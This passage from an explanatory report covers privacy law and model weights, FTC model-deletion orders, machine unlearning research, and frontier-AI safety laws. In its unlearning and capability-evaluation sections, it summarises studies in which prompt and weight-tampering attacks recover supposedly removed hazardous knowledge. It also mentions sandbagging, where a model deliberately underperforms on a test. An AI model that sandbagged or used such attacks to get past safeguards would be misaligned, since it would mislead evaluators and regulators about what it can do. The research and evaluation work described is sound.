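CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, joined other industry groups in asking Newsom to veto the bill. They called the wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objected that the bill did not define AI systems. The second objection is stronger, since "capable" could mean capable after one question, after a jailbreak or after 100,000 attempts. Calling an AI system a format is less strange than the groups suggest, because the bill's list of formats also includes encrypted files, which are likewise unreadable until someone applies the right key.

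The Act also excludes "publicly available information" from its definition of personal information, so much of what a model memorizes from the open web may fall outside it. The GDPR has no such general exclusion. The version that named model weights would have narrowed this difference by no longer treating information gathered through mass scraping as publicly available.

No public enforcement case appears to have applied the new wording to a model, so California companies have no ruling on whether a filter is enough, or on how much effort to assume when deciding whether a model is "capable."

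### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb has relied on this duty in two complaints against OpenAI. In the first, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), noyb told Austria's regulator that OpenAI could neither correct false information about people nor explain where it came from. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure in the complaint. ChatGPT had got his date of birth wrong, and OpenAI told him it could not prevent this.

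The second complaint concerned a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

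Ireland's regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, according to noyb's case page (2025). It was still handling the complaint in October 2026, according to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks. Jansen and Meyerdierks stress that such hallucinations are new content, not copies of mistakes in the training data. The weights may therefore contain no record of Holmen's supposed crimes that OpenAI could find and delete. The model may have combined his name with the usual patterns of crime reporting.

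Jansen and Meyerdierks also argue that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks straightforward on that test, because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as fact and gave a place, a date and a prison sentence. The EDPB likewise accepts that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate.

Whether OpenAI could comply by blocking the false answer depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data. On the Hamburg authority's view, the right to correction covers only inputs and outputs, so a filter that reliably blocks a false statement leaves nothing in the model to correct. On the EDPB's view, a wrong date of birth may be personal data in the weights, in which case the company still stores it even if a filter blocks it from the output. The EDPB lists output filters, and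 techniques that remove or suppress personal data after training, among the measures that can reduce the risk to people, but it does not say that they satisfy the duty to correct.

Blocking is also a poor correction. A filter on Schrems's name would stop true statements along with false ones, and users would still not learn his date of birth. To correct the error, OpenAI would have to make ChatGPT give the right date, either by changing the weights or by having the system look it up. Holmen mainly needs the story to stop appearing, so reliable blocking would help him more. noyb concedes that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web, a change to the system around the model. The fine-tuning noyb requests would change the weights, but noyb defines success by the model's answers.

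If the weights contain a true but private fact about Holmen, such as his medical history, a filter protects him only while everyone uses the filtered product. Anyone who obtains the weights can try to extract the fact. The case for a right that covers the weights is therefore much stronger for such facts than for invented crimes.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice (CJEU) has not ruled on whether a language model's weights are personal data, but its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* affects the question. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link each comment to its writer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions,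 found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

The press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". Comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) passed to a recipient can be personal data for the SRB, which can identify who wrote them, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to do so. The SRB still had to tell the people who commented about the transfer, because that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

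Chiara (2025) calls this the "relative approach". Applied to AI, it means the same weights could be personal data for one company but not for another. A developer that still has the training data can check whether an address is genuine more easily than a company that only downloaded the model.

But the ruling is of limited help to AI companies. A recipient of pseudonymised comments lacks the list that connects them to names, whereas a language model's user can type a name into the prompt, and the model may output other information about that person. The relative approach is more useful where a model has memorized records without names, such as anonymised notes that only the hospital can link to patients.

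The judgment also makes the Hamburg authority's narrow reading of "relating to" harder to defend. The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author by its nature, so the EDPS did not have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish the link. A model that reproduces someone's published opinion contains something much closer to an opinion than tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" are.

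### Proposed changes and decisions in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A company with no realistic means of identifying anyone from a model could more easily have argued that the GDPR did not apply to the weights it held. The EDPB and EDPS objected, and the EDPS warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

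By early 2026, the member states had dropped the new definition from their draft in the Council of the EU. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October and announced it in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

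The Council would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", though people would have a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would let companies' profits override people's rights in almost every case. The change would make it easier to justify having personal data in a model, but it would not determine whether a model contains any. People could still ask for access, correction or erasure, and the company's answer would depend on what the weights contain.

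Another proposal more directly addresses data left in a model. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, with limited exceptions. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that is involved in AI training or use even though the developer did not seek it. A revised Council draft covered cases where erasing the data is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. The controller would then have to protect the data "against any further processing", according to Agence Europe.

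The Council's draft assumes, contrary to the Hamburg paper, that sensitive data can remain in a model. It also lets a company protect the data instead of removing it when removal is too difficult. Taken literally, the protection requirement would be impossible to meet, because storing weights that contain personal data is already processing. The negotiators would need to specify which uses the company must prevent. A ban on outputs containing the data would be achievable for a chatbot, but much harder to enforce once a developer has released the weights.

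A regulator can also decide a case about AI training without examining the model's weights. On 17 November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority, APD, published a decision on an app for creating personalised chatbots. It found that the company had a legitimate interest in training its model on ordinary conversations, partly because users could reasonably expect this. The company needed explicit consent for sensitive conversations, such as those about health or sexual orientation, and did not have it. It had also told users too little about how it used their conversations.

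The APD reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply, after which it faces a penalty of €1,000 a day for each of two breaches. The training on sensitive conversations was unlawful because consent was missing, whether or not the model had memorized any of them. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

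## Unlearning mandates and deletion orders

A company that trained a model on data it had no right to use can delete the data and still keep most of the benefit, because deleting the data doesn't change the model's weights. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has therefore ordered some companies to delete their models as well. Courts and data protection regulators can make similar orders, and individuals can ask a company to erase information about them. Deleting a whole model is technically simple, but erasing specific information from a model while keeping the rest is much harder.

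### Orders to delete models

The FTC created the remedy in 2019 in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the order covered consumers' data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from that data.

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on facial recognition for most users without asking, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when people deactivated their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos. The company had 90 days to do so and confirmed in January 2022 that it had complied, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Commissioner Rohit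 Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction", JOLT Digest reports. In earlier privacy settlements, Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built or improved with the data.

In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC required the company to destroy both the data it had collected without proper parental consent and any "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms developed with that data. Nobody had identified any such product, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

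The definition of "affected work product" covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so the FTC does not have to show that the model's weights contain a photo or a record of a child's body weight. Getty made a comparable argument about Stable Diffusion in London and lost, because the test in UK law is whether the model is an infringing copy.

The same breadth becomes a problem with a general-purpose language model, since one person's improperly obtained blog post would be enough to require deleting the whole model. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases like the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Deletion is much more appropriate for a facial recognition model built from one app's photos, because nearly all of the model's value comes from the disputed data.

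Later orders did not all require companies to delete algorithms. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*, Amazon's security camera company Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. A separate settlement over children's voice recordings required Amazon to delete only data.

In December 2023 the FTC applied the deletion remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The legal scholar Christina Lee objects to extending deletion to cases like this in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. She distinguishes harm done in creating a model from harm done in using it, and concludes that deletion is often inappropriate. The distinction matters because a company that deletes a model can train a replacement on lawful data and misuse it in the same way.

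The FTC now seems less inclined to order deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard it as one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. In 2014, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, said in April that it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*).

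### Erasure requests and injunctions

A GDPR erasure request clearly covers the training data, subject to exceptions. Whether it also covers the model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) consider it extreme to read the law as requiring a company to delete an entire model because one person asked. The company could retrain without that person's data, but it may receive thousands of requests. It could process them in batches, although California gives businesses only 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension.

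Suppressing outputs may sometimes be enough. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage. The comparison works for a chatbot whose weights stay on the company's servers, but it works badly for an open-weight model because people can run it without the company's filters.

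A court injunction can cover both a model's weights and its outputs, as the Munich court's order in *GEMA v OpenAI* did. OpenAI might be able to comply with the ban on storing the lyrics in Germany by hosting the model in another country, but it would still have to keep the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers.

| Order or request | Training data | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Delete photos from deactivated accounts | Delete models built from users' photos | No order |
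| WW/Kurbo | Delete children's data | Delete any models built from it | No order |
| Amazon voice recordings | Delete | No order | No order |
| OkCupid | No deletion | No deletion | No order |
| GDPR erasure request | Delete, with exceptions | Disputed | Suppression may be enough |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | No order | Stop storing lyrics in Germany | Stop reproducing lyrics |

### What each method changes and costs

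Full retraining trains new weights from scratch on a dataset that excludes the unwanted data. Computer scientists often call it the "gold standard" because data never used in training cannot have affected the weights. It is also the most expensive method. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 900 to 1,800 days on one A100 graphics processor, and the largest models need far more. The developer must also find every copy of the data and, for a request about photographs, decide what to do with family pictures and images in which the person appears in the background.

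A developer can reduce the cost of removing data by training a model in separable parts and later retraining only the parts that used the data. Bogen and colleagues call this structural removal. It requires planning before the first training run, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the existing model through further training. Where ordinary training lowers the loss on every document, a common unlearning method raises it on the documents to forget while keeping it low on a sample of other text. In symbols, it minimises

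$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the method gives to preserving everything else. If $\alpha$ is too low, the model loses unrelated abilities, and if it is too high, the model forgets too little. Other methods train the model on wrong answers or disrupt its intermediate calculations when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject.

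Unlearning takes much less computation than retraining. Chu and colleagues developed a version for models that write computer code, which can memorize passwords and email addresses from public software projects. Their method targets only the sensitive string and tries to preserve the code around it. On the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it reduced measured memorization by 94 per cent and kept 99 per cent of the model's performance. It took about 47 seconds per sample, so the 50,000 sensitive samples they collected would take about 27 days.

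Chu and colleagues measured memorization by how well the model predicted the text, and used its average score on code it had never seen as the threshold for safety. The threshold is a sensible control on outputs, but a model with a low score may still hold traces of a password in its weights.

Model editing changes a particular fact. In 2022, researchers led by Kevin Meng showed that altering the weights in one layer of a model could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This kind of edit suits a demand for correction, such as Max Schrems's complaint about his date of birth, better than a demand for erasure. Editing one fact takes little compute, but related facts may not change with it. A model edited to give a new date of birth may still give an age that fits the old one.

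Developers can also filter the data before training a model. Filtering can take less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but applying it to an existing model means training a new one.

Output filters leave the model's weights unchanged and are quick to install and update, though the company pays to run them on every query. A filter that blocks someone's address also has to recognise the address, so the company may need to keep the information it is suppressing.

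### Why removal and suppression are different

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers including Cooper, Grimmelmann and Lemley, argue that policymakers expect unlearning to achieve two different goals. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model's weights, and suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs. Only full retraining and structural removal guarantee that the data's effect is gone from the weights. Bogen and colleagues classify most methods presented as unlearning for generative models, including model editing and output filters, as suppression.

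They divide what a developer might want a model to unlearn into three categories:

- **Observed information** is data that the model processed in training, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567".
- **Latent information** was not in the training data but follows from patterns in it. If one document puts Carlos at Susan's party on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer where Carlos will be.
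- **Higher-order concepts** are complex combinations of the two, such as Spiderman, gravity or mathematical reasoning.

"Latent information" is narrower here than latent knowledge, which also includes memorized text. Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. The boundary around observed information matters more, because a developer can find a sentence in a dataset and delete it but cannot do the same with an inference.

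Removing a source therefore does not remove what a model can learn from other sources. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Those images included people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse. A developer could also remove images of cartoon mice, but that would discard a lot of harmless material and might still not stop the model from drawing him.

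Private facts can return in the same way. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of many similar patients who consented. A user who types in the first patient's age and address may get a correct guess about that person's health. The user can also put the deleted information into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if the developer had never removed it.

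Even complete control over a model's outputs would not make them harmless, because the harm depends on what people do with them. An innocuous fact about a chemical reaction may be the one detail a poisoner is missing. Deleting everything that could help someone make a toxic molecule would mean deleting high-school chemistry from the model.

The argument is strongest for concepts and inferences and much weaker for exact text. In the book studies, Llama 3.1 70B assigned negligible probabilities to long passages from books it had not been trained on, even when it had been trained on the author's earlier work. Removing every copy of a novel from the training data would therefore almost certainly stop a retrained model from reciting it. The retrained model might still produce Susan's phone number, but only as one guess among millions, with nothing to connect it to her. Removal is a reasonable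 demand for a book or a phone number, provided the regulator accepts the cost.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, rather than impose massive fines because an output still resembles the deleted data. That standard would be fair to a chatbot operator, who can correct a failure when someone reports it. Developers of open-weight models can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so there is a case for expecting more of them before release.

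### Tests of whether the knowledge is gone

A model that has forgotten a fact and one that merely withholds it can give the same answer to a question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition that separates them. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

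$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a founding date of 1949 would have led to predictably different weights after unlearning, then the weights still hold information about the date.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model again on 628 of the facts and questioned it about 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model the other facts, so correct answers about them must have come from what was already in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

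$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method tested, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning, and those results suggest that tests using recently added facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

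In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology on 65 versions of a Llama 3 model. They used a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They first tried to recover the knowledge with specially designed prompts, then by altering the weights or the model's internal calculations. The table shows three of the methods and the original model, with a separate score for the quality of written answers.

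| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest attack on the model itself | Writing score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect on the first two tests. A regulator who could only send prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone, yet very little further training brought most of it back. Tamper Attack Resistance held up far better, but the model could barely write fluently afterwards. A forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of what the model can still do.

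These models were small, and the methods dated from early 2025. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested twenty published methods that change the weights, and none demonstrably removed a secret. The secrets were invented personal details, which they placed in a model's weights, its prompt or a database it could search. They then ran the model as an agent, a system that reasons in steps and uses tools. Besides the final answer, they checked the agent's written reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' replies, the retrieved documents and a summary of its work.

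Some of the methods left the model able to reveal the secret when asked directly, while others ruined the agent or failed to match a model retrained without the secret. One method, which trained the model to refuse, resisted the researchers' attempts to extract the secret, but they could not verify that it was gone. The only technique that achieved selective forgetting garbles the input before the model processes it, which is a form of suppression. The best method also differed between base models, so a good result on Llama is weak evidence about a different model.

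Because the details were invented, Yu and colleagues must have added them to the weights after the original training. Deeb and Roger's findings suggest this should have made the details easier to unlearn, which makes the poor results more striking. But Yu and colleagues searched for leaks without examining or retraining the weights, so they could prove that a secret remained but not that it was gone.

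Yu and colleagues also criticise two standard tests, TOFU and MUSE, for counting a refusal as forgetting and checking only the final answer. In one experiment, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date still appeared in the reply from the database. When a secret was in the prompt or database, it leaked on 22 to 86 per cent of queries. Changing the model's weights could not have prevented these leaks, so a company that receives an erasure request has to search its databases as well as its model. How serious such leaks are depends on who can read the agent's records, because a customer who sees only the answer would not have learned the date.

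### Filtering the data before training

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer may do better to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

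Their filter worked in two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90 per cent of documents were not flagged. A small language model then screened the rest to select which to discard. This second stage used about 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the main model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total.

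The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers on the hazardous topics one at a time. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. Even harmless further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

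This is much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than any of the unlearning studies provide, because the researchers knew what the models had processed. Filtering the training data also makes misuse more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few thousand more training steps cost an attacker very little, so they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The biology papers came from a larger set of data and tests, also covering chemistry and cybersecurity, that cost more than $200,000 to create. From that figure, O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars.

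The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. A chatbot with web search could therefore make up for much of what its developer had filtered out, although a person with a search engine could often find the same passages.

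Filtering does not seem to work for bad behaviour either. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost anywhere in its training data. Teaching the models false biology also did not help and often raised their scores on the hazardous topics.

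The experiment does not show how well filtering works at larger scale. The models were small, were not trained as chatbots and only answered multiple-choice questions. A more capable model may be able to use the ordinary biology that remains to infer what the filter removed. Bogen and colleagues describe this problem of latent information. The virus-shell predictions of Anthropic's models may be an example, since the company had not explicitly trained the models for the task and there may have been no obvious set of documents to remove.

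### What a regulator could verify

The FTC has relied on proof of process. In the Kurbo case, the company had to provide a written statement, "sworn under penalty of perjury", that it had destroyed any affected work product, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). A sworn statement suits an order to delete a whole model, since the company either deleted the files or did not. But it depends on the company knowing where all the copies are. After Clarifai reported its deletions, The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the company knew whether the models survived in some form through licensing or in models derived from them.

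A company that claims to have retrained could show the regulator its list of training files and the records of the new run. The regulator could search the list for the deleted data, although it might miss paraphrases and partial copies. It could not check the claim by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because randomness in training can make two runs on the same data produce different models.

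Behavioural tests show whether a system still outputs the information. They take few resources to run and fit orders about outputs, such as the Munich court's order to stop reproducing lyrics. A useful standard would fix the prompts, decoding settings and number of attempts, and record refusals separately from wrong answers. For an agent, it would also cover the reasoning and tool results that other people can see. Passing such a test is weak evidence of what the weights contain, as the results for representation rerouting show.

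Tests of resistance to relearning come closest to checking removal. They require access to the weights, or a company willing to run the test under supervision, and a comparison with a model that never had the information, because any model can be taught a fact. Deeb and Roger warn that timing how fast a model relearns is unreliable, since some methods are designed to slow further training without removing anything. Their test avoids this problem by asking the model only about facts that the retraining left out.

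That design suits a large body of hazardous knowledge, where a regulator can reveal some facts and hold back others. It is hard to apply to one person's erasure request, because the model may hold only their address and date of birth. A regulator could pool several hundred people's requests, retrain a copy of the model on some of their details and ask it about the rest. But the company or the regulator would then have to keep and process the data those people had asked the company to erase.

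## Dangerous capabilities in safety laws and model cards

A chatbot that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Refusals alone don't satisfy recent safety laws for the most advanced models, which require developers to assess what their models could do if misused and to tell a regulator, the public or both how they manage the danger. The findings depend heavily on how thorough the assessment is, and the laws differ on how thorough it must be.

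### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

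Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attack and their weights against theft.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or recall them was due to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

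The Act says little about how to test a model. The details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects of these developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the $10^{25}$ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them much less capable than the leading ones.

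The chapter's definition of "model" normally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including versions with few safeguards or none. A company that signs the Code therefore can't limit its assessment to the version it sells. The company must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

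For each of these risks, the company sets measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one the model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainties. The chapter lists under-elicitation as one such uncertainty, meaning that the testers may not have gotten the model's best performance.

### The Code's standard of effort

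The chapter defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", so that tests measure the full range of what people are likely to get from the model. Testers must use methods that are at least state of the art. Examples include better prompts, more computing time, access to tools, and fine-tuning. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

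At a minimum, the testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario. This defines the required effort more precisely than a phrase such as "reasonable effort". Careful prompting and known jailbreaks may be enough for a scenario involving an amateur with a chatbot subscription, but for one involving a criminal group that has stolen the weights, the testers have to try fine-tuning, because the group could do the same.

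The weakness of this standard is that the company writes the scenarios, so it can set itself an easy test by imagining only unskilled attackers. The chapter's rules on protecting weights are much more specific about attackers. They describe outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. The rules on elicitation contain no such figures. Adding them would make it easier to tell whether a company had tried hard enough.

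The chapter specifies that evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's intermediate calculations and token probabilities. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The budget should also cover finding refusals and software faults that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Companies must generally also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

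Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". This gives the regulator risk estimates for both the product and the model's underlying abilities. The report must explain how the testers elicited those abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

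The public may see much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary. The AI Office is therefore largely responsible for judging whether a company elicited a model's capabilities properly, and it needs specialists to do this. The drafting experts wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

The Code does not require a company to remove a dangerous ability it finds. Safeguards can make the risk acceptable if, given how the company distributes the model, they are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A company with a closed chatbot can therefore comply while the model's weights retain the ability.

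### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law's main term is "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will materially contribute to certain severe harms, including the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

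Because the definition covers "storage," weights on a company's server can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone has prompted the model, for instance if someone could steal them. But the definition also addresses outputs, excluding the risk from information that a model outputs if people can find much the same information outside AI models.

Developers must publish reports on their models' capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any outside evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and govern the use of models inside the company. Large developers send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The law can therefore apply to a model that only the company's own staff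 are using.

The legislature justified this reporting partly on the grounds that dangerous capabilities could "emerge" in frontier models. It also conceded, in findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A frontier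 model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. That is ten times the EU's threshold.

The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in effect since August 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
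| Standard for elicitation | Match likely misusers, under the voluntary Code | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework |
| Who receives the findings | AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and state authorities |

A developer in California or New York that tests lightly could truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous. Publication lets outside experts criticise a weak framework, but they can't easily tell what a better test would have found. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and might use that power to specify how developers test.

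### Why a first score is a lower bound

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was unclear, because it ran out of time or because it refused. A first score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do on that test. Evaluators use elicitation to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

Better prompts and worked examples make clear what the tester wants. Tools can matter more, because a model that has to write an attack program without running it can't test its work. Testers can connect the model to scaffolding, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results, keep notes and try again. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals or get the model used to the format of a task. It can also teach the model new abilities, so testers need to check that the model already had the ability they are measuring. Deeb and Roger did this by asking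 only about facts they had left out of the retraining.

Repeated attempts matter here for the same reason as in the extraction of books. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would fail 70 per cent of the time, but ten attempts would produce at least one success about 97 per cent of the time. The institute also recorded how far models got as they used more tokens, up to 100 million per run, because a model that stops at a low limit may only have run out of tokens.

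When Che and colleagues tested representation rerouting, an unlearning method, the strongest prompt attack raised the biology score by 2 percentage points, while the strongest attack on the model itself raised it by 40. If a law required only prompt-based tests, those tests would miss most of that ability.

Laboratories and governments also test models without safeguards, because when a model refuses, testers learn how the safeguard performs but not what the model could do without it. That ability matters if someone later finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, the AI Security Institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access to reproduce "conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do".

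A high test score can still exaggerate the danger, because the answers may have been in the training data or the test may be easier than the real task. More elicitation corrects neither problem, so a lower bound on a model's test score doesn't establish a minimum level of harm.

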